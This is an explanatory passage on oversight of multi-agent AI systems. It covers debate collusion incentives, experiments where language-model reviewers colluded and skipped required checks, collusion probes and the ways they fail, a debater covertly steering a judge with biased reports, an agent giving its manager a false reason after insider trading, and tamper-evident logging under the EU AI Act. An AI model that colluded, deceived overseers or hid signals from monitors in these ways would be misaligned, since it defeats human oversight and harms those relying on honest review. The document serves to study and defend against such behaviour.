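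When rewards sum to one, repeated play alone does not give debaters a reason to collude. Suppose Alice and Bob swap roles after every debate, always propose wrong answers, and never expose each other. Over two debates, each earns 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, the same as if they had exposed each other (0.2 + 0.8).

A small side benefit, such as saved effort, can make silence worthwhile. The benefit per debate must be at least 0.7 × (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), where δ is the chance of another debate after each one. That minimum is 0.7 points for a single debate, but only about 0.04 points if the chance of another is 90%.

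Debaters can gain side benefits even when every verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can often choose between several true arguments for the same conclusion. They can use that choice to influence what else the judge learns, and a reward based only on the verdict does nothing to stop them.

Shared weights can also weaken the incentive to object. If both debaters are copies of one model and each counts the other's reward as its own, Bob loses nothing by staying silent, because the pair earns 1 point whether or not he objects.

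Finally, both debaters may want the same outcome. Suppose each gains *g* extra points whenever the judge approves the wrong answer, perhaps because both want a certain program deployed. Bob then expects 0.8 + 0.2*g* points from exposing the error and 0.1 + 0.9*g* from staying silent. He does better by staying silent if *g* is greater than 1, meaning that he values the outcome more than the most he could win in the debate.

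In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models set prices in a simulated market and tested which differences between them made collusion harder to sustain. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to the other's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one only lowered it to 21%, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. The markup rose to 36% with three sellers, but fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. Adding a third reviewer may therefore not prevent collusion, although reviewing work differs from setting prices in many ways.

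### When several agents act as one

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, offer a way to decide whether a group is effectively a single agent. They compare a detailed causal model of the members with a simpler model of one agent pursuing one goal. The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model correctly predicts its behaviour, including after someone changes the members' incentives or surroundings.

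One of their examples is actor-critic, a common machine learning design. The actor chooses whatever action the critic rates highest, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither aims for a high reward, but together they behave like one agent that does. If a designer changes which action brings the most reward, the critic's ratings change and the actor's choice follows.

Two agents with the same goal don't necessarily act as one. Suppose each chooses 0 or 1. Each earns 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would pick 1 for both. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. They act as one only if each chooses on the assumption that the other will follow the best joint plan.

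The researchers also tested the idea on a simulation of 1,000 citizens in five countries who vote on pollution levels. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. When the median vote decided, this approach reduced the prediction error by 88.6% compared with assuming that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the error rose by 9.3%. The decision rule therefore affects how closely a group behaves like a single agent.

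An overseer could apply a similar test to a debate by doubling Alice's reward for an approved answer and leaving Bob's unchanged. Bob still earns 0.8 points by exposing an error and 0.1 by saying nothing, so a real opponent would keep objecting. But the pair now earns 1.9 points in total if he says nothing and 1.2 if he objects. If Bob's objections become rarer, he is probably acting for the pair. The test works only if Bob knows about the change or continues training under it. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest debate as an application, but they did not test their method on language models.

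They also prove that a group is not an agent in any meaningful sense if none of its members' policies respond to changes elsewhere in the system. The proof requires the simpler model to keep all the information on which the group acts. The result could help an overseer rule out a group that adapts its strategy to reach a shared goal. It does not rule out fixed habits, such as two reviewers always approving each other's work.

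### Collusion that outlasts its reward

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied how such a habit persists. In each round, two agents checked separate Python functions for bugs and then reviewed each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to approve only after reading the other's complete log. But the logs were at least 2,000 characters long, and agents could send only two messages of 200 characters each, so the only permitted verdict was to reject. Agents earned 10 points if their verdict matched whether the other's work was actually correct, so approving usually earned the points. Cahyono counted a round as collusive if both agents approved.

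The experiment used pairs of GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite agents. Cahyono saved 15 histories per model at the point where a pair had colluded twice, then resumed each history under different conditions. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents approved.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with a notice to the agents | 56% | 100% | 97% |
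| 10-point penalty for breaking the rule, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and past messages disappear | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops and all memory disappears | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward was needed to start the collusion, but the agents' memory kept it going.

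Cahyono also replaced one member of each pair with a fresh copy. When the reward had stopped, the fresh copy never approved, so the pair no longer colluded. But the remaining agent still broke the rule in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini.

When the reward continued, collusion usually returned. It returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, while pairs in which both members were new colluded that quickly in 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs. DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five rounds, even when both members were new. Using a newcomer from a different developer did not prevent collusion, which returned in 69 of 90 such runs, compared with 38 of 90 for new pairs with the same combination of models.

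"Collusion" is a strong word for some of this behaviour. Following the rule would have meant rejecting all the work, and most of what the agents approved was probably correct. Cahyono accepts that relying on a summary was a reasonable adaptation at first. Once the message limit was gone and Cahyono planted faulty work, agents with a history of colluding approved it in only 2 of 135 cases. They had learned to skip a required check rather than to approve work they knew was wrong. Overseers should still worry, because a reviewer who skips the check will miss any error the summary leaves out.

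The results come mainly from one kind of task, and only from pairs that had colluded within ten rounds, so they may overstate how persistent collusion is in general.

### What a collusion detector detects

Reading the agents' messages is not always enough to detect collusion. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that agents in one environment put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. The researchers instead used *probes*, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity while it writes.

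They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluding case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Their best methods scored 0.99 to 1.00 on a blackjack game in which colluding players signalled to one another. This performance carried over only partly to collusion that nobody had instructed.

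Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, argue that the test scores of earlier collusion detectors are misleading. In those tests, all of the colluders and none of the honest agents had been instructed to collude, so a detector could score well by recognising the instruction. They built a new test in which committees of three to eight agents discussed a choice between two options for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 episodes, some members were privately instructed to push the option that the evidence did not support, and they succeeded in 412 of those episodes.

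Mohsin and Rahman identify three pitfalls in testing detectors. One is scoring an episode after the vote. A rule that only looked for votes for the wrong option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it.

Another pitfall is comparing colluders only with agents that never received the instruction to collude. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused. Rose and colleagues' probe design could not distinguish these refusers from colluders (0.46). A reimplementation of AcMAS, another published detector, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

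Text monitors may miss collusion because the text contains no sign of it, so a probe's higher detection rate does not establish that probes are the better way to monitor agents. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the wrong option before the vote. A classifier given every member's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of honest episodes. The strongest probe caught 86%, but mostly because it could detect the private instruction.

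The table shows how AUROC changed under stricter tests.

| Detector | Easier test | AUROC | Stricter test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the discussion | After the vote | 0.97 | Before the vote | 0.67 |
| AcMAS reimplementation | Colluders against agents without the instruction | 0.93 | Colluders against refusers | 0.57 |
| Strongest probe | Colluders against refusers | 1.00 | The same, with the instruction removed from the text | 0.61 |
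| Probe trained on agents' own choices | Colluders against refusers | 0.93 | The same, with the instruction removed from the text | 0.73 |

Removing the instruction gives a probe text unlike anything in its training, which could explain some of the drop. But the probe in the last row kept more of its accuracy after the same change. Mohsin and Rahman trained it on agents that all received the same instruction and could accept or refuse, so it had to learn something about the decision itself.

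An overseer who wants to validate a detector needs several comparison groups:

- agents that receive an instruction to collude and refuse
- agents that coordinate in private for an honest purpose
- agents that openly prefer the option the colluders want
- agents that receive identical instructions and make different choices
- agents that acquired the goal in training and have no instruction to collude

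For the last group, the strongest probe ranked agents almost perfectly (0.995), but at its original threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest comparison runs. The probe trained on agents' choices flagged none of the honest runs, but it caught only 14% of the colluding runs. An overseer therefore has to reset the threshold using honest cases from the task at hand.

When collusion is rare, even a probe with a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. On the committee task, the probe trained on agents' choices caught 45% of collusion attempts, with a false alarm rate of 1%. If 10 of 10,000 decisions involved collusion, the probe would catch four or five of them and raise about 100 false alarms. An overseer could use it to choose which cases to examine, but should not overturn a decision because of an alarm alone.

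A detector that recognises instructions is still useful when the overseer cannot see them, for example when an attacker has slipped one into an agent's input. Text monitors also remain necessary. When agents colluded without being instructed to and discussed it openly, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance at detecting the collusion, while a simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89.

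### Which safeguards work

Starting each case with a fresh context is the best-supported way to prevent collusion. It ended collusion in all 45 of Cahyono's histories, and agents that remember nothing cannot reward or punish one another for past verdicts. Deleting only part of the memory is much less reliable. A fresh context does not remove a goal that training has put into the weights, and the separation between agents can fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

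Replacing one member of a pair may not stop collusion, because the other can bring the habit to its next partner if it keeps its memory. An overseer who replaces one agent should therefore also wipe the other's memory. Using models from different developers reduces favouritism and may reduce shared errors, but Cahyono's results show that it does not reliably prevent collusion.

Limiting communication can help or hurt. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two members of a cooperating group a private channel without telling them to misuse it. They measured the pair's advantage by how much closer the two came to their best possible rewards than the rest of the group did. The advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but about half would show a rise by chance, so this is weak evidence that a private channel leads agents to collude.

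There is better evidence for monitoring a private channel between two agents. When a monitor running the same model as the agents read the private messages and reported any coordination to the whole group, the pair's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 matched runs. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 6.1. In another experiment, colluding agents spread false claims about when someone was available. Giving every agent a trusted record of the person's schedule reduced acceptance of these claims from 8 cases in 40 to none.

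In Cahyono's experiment, however, the narrow channel made the rule impossible to follow. Agents should have a channel that the overseer can read and that is large enough for the evidence the rules require. Before punishing agents for breaking a rule, the overseer should check that they can follow it.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents about monitoring generally reduced collusion only slightly. However, an agent implicitly prompted to collude did so significantly more after learning that its thoughts would be monitored.

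The overseer can test directly whether a reviewer still does its job by planting work with known faults and counting how often the reviewer approves it. If a reviewer approves 5% of faulty work, the overseer needs 59 planted cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such approval. The overseer should also give the same cases to a fresh copy of the reviewer. If the fresh copy catches many more faults, the reviewer's history is probably the problem, and if both miss the same ones, the model is probably not good enough for the task. The planted work has to look like ordinary work, or a colluding reviewer could be strict only when it recognises a test. Cahyono used planted faults to measure the agents' behaviour, so the results do not show whether expecting such tests would discourage collusion.

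## Keeping a record that an outsider can audit

Planted faults can expose a lenient reviewer while a system is in use. An auditor who questions a decision months later has only the stored record, and must be able to tell whether anyone has altered or removed part of it.

### Five questions to ask of a record

Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions, each tied to one question an auditor must answer. The table applies them to the transcript of a debate about whether a program is correct and to the minutes of a committee that approved a mortgage, and lists something each record could easily lack.

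| Dimension | Auditor's question | Missing from the debate transcript | Missing from the committee's minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Tests that a debater ran but did not mention | The credit report as the agent received it |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | An earlier debate about the same program that ended in rejection | A first proposal that the rules blocked |
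| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | What the judge could see | When a loan officer confirmed the applicant's income |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The judge's model version and the author of its instructions | The tool that read the payslips |
| Evidence integrity | Can we trust the record? | Protection against someone editing the file | Protection against an administrator changing an entry |

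A log can list an action without giving enough detail to reconstruct it, so Nian and colleagues measure coverage, the share of actions the log lists, separately from fidelity, the share of necessary details its entries keep. If a committee makes ten tool calls and the log lists nine, each with three of the five details an auditor needs, its coverage is 90% and its fidelity is 60%.

They also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never stores, nobody can tell from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many events the log contains. For example, a bank may require a loan officer to confirm freelance earnings before they count as income. If the log omits the time of the confirmation, nobody can tell from it whether the bank complied, even if it records a thousand events. A designer should therefore write down the rules and list the fields each one needs before designing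 the log.

Gaps in a log are harder to interpret. If a log contains no discussion between judges, they may not have had one, or the software may not have recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of every phase, but consider the problem open.

### Stated reasons and real ones

A complete transcript can still mislead, because the reasons an agent gives may not be the ones that drove its decision. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on language models that trade. In one study, an agent traded on inside information and then gave its manager a false reason. In another, the inputs that models said mattered did not match the ones that drove their answers. A similar case occurred in debate, when the gpt-oss judge approved a faulty program because of a special rule the program did not contain.

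Long transcripts also make it hard to find where a decision went wrong. On a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, the best method that Ren and colleagues cite identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

### Steering the judge with true statements

Holland and colleagues argue that a debater may have used a debate for another purpose even if every statement in it is accurate and the verdict is right. In their example, Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe. She also wants the judge to conclude that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which is not part of the question. She can choose evidence that establishes the danger and also points towards neglect.

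Alice's total payoff can be written as Φ + λΨ, where Φ is 1 if she wins and 0 if she loses, Ψ measures her success at a hidden aim, and λ is how much she cares about that aim. The danger is greatest when many arguments would win, since she can then pick whichever best serves her hidden aim.

The formal result uses the doubly-efficient debate protocol, in which Alice states a probability for each uncertain step and a random draw decides that step's outcome. She adds a small bias Δ to every probability if neglect caused the damage and subtracts Δ otherwise.

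Suppose each true probability is 50% and Δ is one percentage point. After 100 steps, a reader who knew her code would expect either 51 or 49 "yes" outcomes. Chance variation would mostly hide this difference, and the reader would guess the cause correctly about 58% of the time. After 10,000 steps, the expected numbers are 5,100 and 4,900, and the reader would be right about 98% of the time. In general, over *T* steps:

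information revealed ≥ *c* × *h* × min(1, Δ²*T*)

Here *h* is the initial uncertainty about the hidden fact, in bits, and *c* is an unspecified constant. Halving the bias quadruples the number of steps Alice needs. (The paper's discussion section has Δ*T*, but the theorem uses Δ squared.) The theorem assumes that every step is uncertain, with a probability between 1% and 99%.

An honest Bob would catch a bias of one percentage point. But if the bias Δ is below 1/(16*d*), Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation supports her answer. Here *d* is 150 × *K*, and *K* measures how strongly errors in individual steps affect the final answer. Even with *K* = 1, this condition requires a bias below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Alice would then need about 5.8 million steps to reveal as much as in the 10,000-step example.

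The theorem therefore gives little reason to worry about this code in a short debate. The bridge example is more worrying because a debater working in prose can choose whole facts instead of slightly adjusting probabilities, and the theorem does not measure that freedom. It measures how much information the debate reveals, not whether the judge notices it or comes to believe something false.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge the average error in Alice's last *W* reports as well as any single report. With *K* = 1 and *W* = 10,000, this exposes a constant bias of 1/15,000 or more. An Alice with such a bias wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest one still wins at least 60%. The largest bias she can hide is then about six times smaller, which cuts the information she can reveal by a factor of about 39. However, the check is designed to detect a steady bias in one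 direction. Alice could alternately raise and lower her reports so that the errors cancel out in the average.

An auditor should check whether a debater's statements were true and what evidence it left out. The record therefore has to include everything the debaters could see, not just what they quoted. A fuller record exposes more private information, so the organisation should limit who can read it.

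### Building the record

The following steps apply to both debates and committees.

1. **Save the set-up.** Before the case begins, store the rules, each model's version and settings, its instructions and its tools. This establishes which configuration the operator declared. It does not prove that the same configuration ran, since vendors sometimes update hosted models without notice.
2. **Store first answers separately.** Save each judge's verdict, or each committee member's finding, before anyone sees the others', because discussion can remove disagreement without removing errors. An outside timestamp proves that the answer existed by then. It does not prove that the members had no other contact.
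3. **Link claims to evidence.** Keep an exact copy of each source and the passage that the agent cited. An auditor can then check whether the passage supports the claim, but the link does not prove that the agent relied on it.
4. **Record actions as they happen.** Include failed attempts, refusals, human approvals and overrides. This prevents a committee from keeping only the last of several attempts, as long as every action has to pass through the software that writes the log.
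5. **Protect the log.** Make it append-only, so that nobody can delete or rewrite entries through the normal software. Then add a hash chain and signatures, and deposit the latest code with an outsider.
6. **Keep what a replay needs.** Store the replies from searches and other tools, because the same search may return something different next year.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proposes a design for the fourth step in which agents can only propose actions. A central program accepts or refuses each proposal and writes exactly one log entry for it, including the reason for any refusal. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. If they acted separately, they could overspend. The central program would accept one proposal and record why it refused the other.

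Sterling proves that such a system always follows its stated rules and records every decision. The proof does not cover badly written rules or false information from outside, and it assumes the software has no bugs that break the design.

### A hash chain worked by hand

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on that entry and the code before it. A toy version starts from 0. For each entry, it adds the previous code to the figure in the entry, multiplies the sum by 7 and keeps the last four digits.

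| Entry | Figure | Original code | Code after someone changes the salary to $6,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly salary | $6,000 | 2000 | 8300 |
| Monthly payments if the bank grants the loan | $2,720 | 3040 | 7140 |
| Highest payments allowed, at 43% of salary | $2,580 | 9340 | 8040 |

For the second entry, the original calculation is (2,000 + 2,720) × 7 = 33,040, which gives the code 3040. Changing the salary changes every code after it. If the forger leaves the old codes in place, an auditor who recalculates them will find the mismatch.

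A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate the codes too. To guard against this, the bank can send the final code, 9340, to an outside archive on the day of the decision. The forged chain ends in 8040, so the auditor can tell that something changed. The archived code also lets the auditor detect whether someone deleted the last entries, since the shorter chain would look consistent by itself.

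The toy rule is easy to cheat, because a forger could adjust another figure until the final code came out as 9340. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this. They may also add a digital signature, which ties an entry to whoever holds a particular secret key. Neither method can detect a salary that was false when the agent first recorded it, or an event that the software never recorded.

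Aegis, a system that checks agents' tool calls before they run, writes signed and hash-chained records of this kind. Nian and colleagues report that it blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, far less than a language model takes to respond. These tests show that protected records are practical, but they did not measure whether auditors reach better conclusions with them.

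Recovering a missing log is much less reliable. Nian and colleagues also describe a method that hides statistical signals in each agent's choice of words, so an auditor can later tell which agent wrote each passage. It attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in ordinary tests, but only 22% to 24% of attributions were correct in a test that removed all the agents' identifiers. The method cannot recover tool calls or approvals that left no trace in the text.

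### Replaying a decision

An auditor can rerun a decision from the stored inputs, but a different result does not prove that someone tampered with the record. In one study that Ren and colleagues cite, leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs 50% to 96% of the time. Getting the same result does not prove that the decision was right either, because some small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate.

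An auditor learns more by changing one input at a time. Suppose a judge approved a program and gave a certain test result as the reason. The auditor runs the judge 20 times with the original debate and 20 times with that test result removed. If approvals fall from 18 to 5, the test result clearly affects this judge's verdicts. If they stay at 18, the stated reason is doubtful, although the other evidence may have been enough for the same verdict. Either way, the auditor learns how the judge tends to behave, but not exactly what happened in the original run. The comparison also requires the same model version, which the vendor may have withdrawn.

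### How independent the auditor is

A good record is of little use if the auditor shares the system's blind spots or has a reason to ignore its own findings. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the system | Protection of the evidence |
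|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system itself or its operators | Model, instructions, tools and hosting | None: the system wrote its own report |
| 1 | Another team with the same managers | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | The system cannot edit the logs, but its provider or operator can |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited organisation pays | At most a cloud provider | Signatures and an outside witness expose later changes |
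| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No learned components, and a separate route to the data | Secure hardware also prevents the provider from inventing records at the start |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints an auditor that uses the system's model to read the system's report, the grades are 3, 0 and 0, so the overall grade is 0. If either side refuses to disclose which model it uses, the auditor can get at most 1 for what it shares with the system.

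The protocol has seven steps. The auditor lists the agents and their permissions, maps who pays and controls each party, and compares their models and tools. The auditor then grades the evidence and tests the system's behaviour. Finally, a named person signs the opinion, and the published report gives all three grades. If the auditor is an AI agent, the same grading applies to it.

Ghanem and Al-Bander have not tested the protocol on a deployed system, but they calculated how it would perform under assumed error rates. In one case, an internal team used a second agent from the same model family and ordinary provider logs. Among faults that the original system missed but that left a usable record, the second agent would catch 9.9%. The team would report 60% of those, so 5.9% would be both caught and reported. Other plausible assumptions gave results from 2.0% to 15.7%, so the exact figure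 means little. A more dependable conclusion is that this team could not detect an operator who rewrote the logs, because nothing in the evidence would reveal the change.

Their calculations also show a weakness in relying on only the lowest grade. An internal team graded 1, 3 and 3 caught and reported at least 51.6% of each kind of fault, compared with 45.8% for an outside firm graded 2, 2 and 2. Readers therefore need all three grades.

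Evidence that is perfectly protected from tampering may still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring service that had to exclude 82 web addresses because it might have read only part of what they returned. For 74 of these, the saved file ended exactly at the software's size limit. A valid signature on such a file proves only that nobody changed the part that the service saved. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that every record state whether the observation finished, what it covered and what it left out. The same problem arises if a debate transcript reaches a length limit.

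Ren and colleagues propose a separate audit agent for trading systems. Ordinary software would store the records, replay decisions and compare the trading agent's accounts with the broker's. In their fictional example, the agent's accounts show 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. A simple program can find that difference. A language model would then trace the cause and draft a report, citing a record for every finding. A person would decide whether to sign the report. The audit agent would come from a different model family and could read the records but not change them.

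Nobody has yet tested this design as a whole. One reason for caution is a study of language models that monitored simulated markets. Their detection scores fell by 8 to 18 points when researchers removed names that revealed each agent's role, which suggests that the monitors had relied on the names. To test the audit agent, Ren and colleagues suggest planting known faults and counting how many affected decisions it finds, and how many of those a simple program misses. Even if a firm's own audit agent did well on this test, Ghanem and Al-Bander would give it a score of at most 1 for who controls it.

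### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

| Duty | Article | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log events automatically | 12 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
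| Let people oversee the system effectively | 14 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Keep logs for at least six months | 19 and 26 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Explain certain decisions to the people affected | 86 | 2 August 2026 | Does not apply |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these parts of the Act to the 2027 and 2028 dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

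The official text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it after its release. Providers must keep the logs for at least six months under Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Six months may be too short to audit a mortgage decision if the loan goes wrong after three years.

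Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that Article 12 does not require logs to be tamper-evident. An organisation could therefore meet the logging duty with records that its own administrators can rewrite. American rules for securities brokers are stricter. Ren and colleagues explain that brokers must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail that can recreate altered and deleted records.

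Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. DLA Piper, a law firm, advises organisations to record and analyse overrides. This is sensible because a log with no overrides could mean either that the system is very good or that the reviewer approves everything.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements (RGPD, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). It covers decisions based on most Annex III systems when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not this right, so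 it is unclear how much effect the right will have before December 2027.

An explanation under Article 86 should come from the record rather than from a justification the model generates afterwards. Someone refused a mortgage needs to know, for example, that the bank counted only $6,000 of their stated income of $6,900.

### A record of one loan

Here is a possible record of the earlier mortgage example, in which the bank limits debt payments to 43% of income. In this version, the loan officer accepts the freelance earnings. The bank sends the latest hash code to an outside archive after entries 4 and 10.

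| Entry | Time | Source | What it records | Stored evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Logging program | Rules, models, instructions and tools in use | Copies of each, with version numbers |
| 2 | 09:02 | Credit agent | Existing debts cost $700 a month | Credit report |
| 3 | 09:02 | Income agent | $6,000 in salary and $900 in unconfirmed freelance earnings | Three payslips and six invoices |
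| 4 | 09:03 | Property agent | The house is worth $300,000 | Valuation |
| 5 | 09:05 | Underwriter | Proposes a loan of $256,200, with total payments at 39.4% of $6,900 | Entries 2 to 4 |
| 6 | 09:06 | Income agent | Objects that only the salary counts so far | Entry 3 and the income rule |
| 7 | 09:06 | Checking program | Blocks the loan, because payments are 45.3% of $6,000 | Entries 2 to 6 |
| 8 | 09:07 | Underwriter | Asks the loan officer about the freelance earnings | Six invoices |
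| 9 | 11:40 | Loan officer | Judges that the earnings will continue | Viewing log: the officer opened two of the six invoices |
| 10 | 11:41 | Checking program | Approves $256,200 with insurance, at 39.4% of income | Entries 2 to 9 |

An auditor could put these questions to it:

| Question | Answer from the record | What the auditor still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Can I reconstruct the decision? | Yes, from the stored documents and findings | Whether the payslips are genuine, by asking the employer |
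| Did the committee try anything else first? | Yes, the program blocked the same loan at 09:06 | Whether the bank ran this application on another day, from a list of all runs |
| Did the approval follow the rules? | Yes: payments are below 43%, the loan includes insurance, and the officer confirmed the earnings first | Whether the checking program applies the rules correctly |
| Which step decided the outcome? | Entry 9: without it, the program blocks the loan again | Whether the underwriter's request described the invoices fairly |
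| Who was responsible for that step? | The loan officer | Whether the officer had enough time and training |
| Has anyone changed the record? | Not since 11:41, if the final code matches the archive's copy | Whether the entries were true when the bank recorded them |

The most important finding is in entry 9. The bank followed its written rule, which requires only the officer's judgment, but the officer had opened just two invoices. The auditor should ask why the officer thought two were enough, then check the officer's other confirmations for the same pattern.
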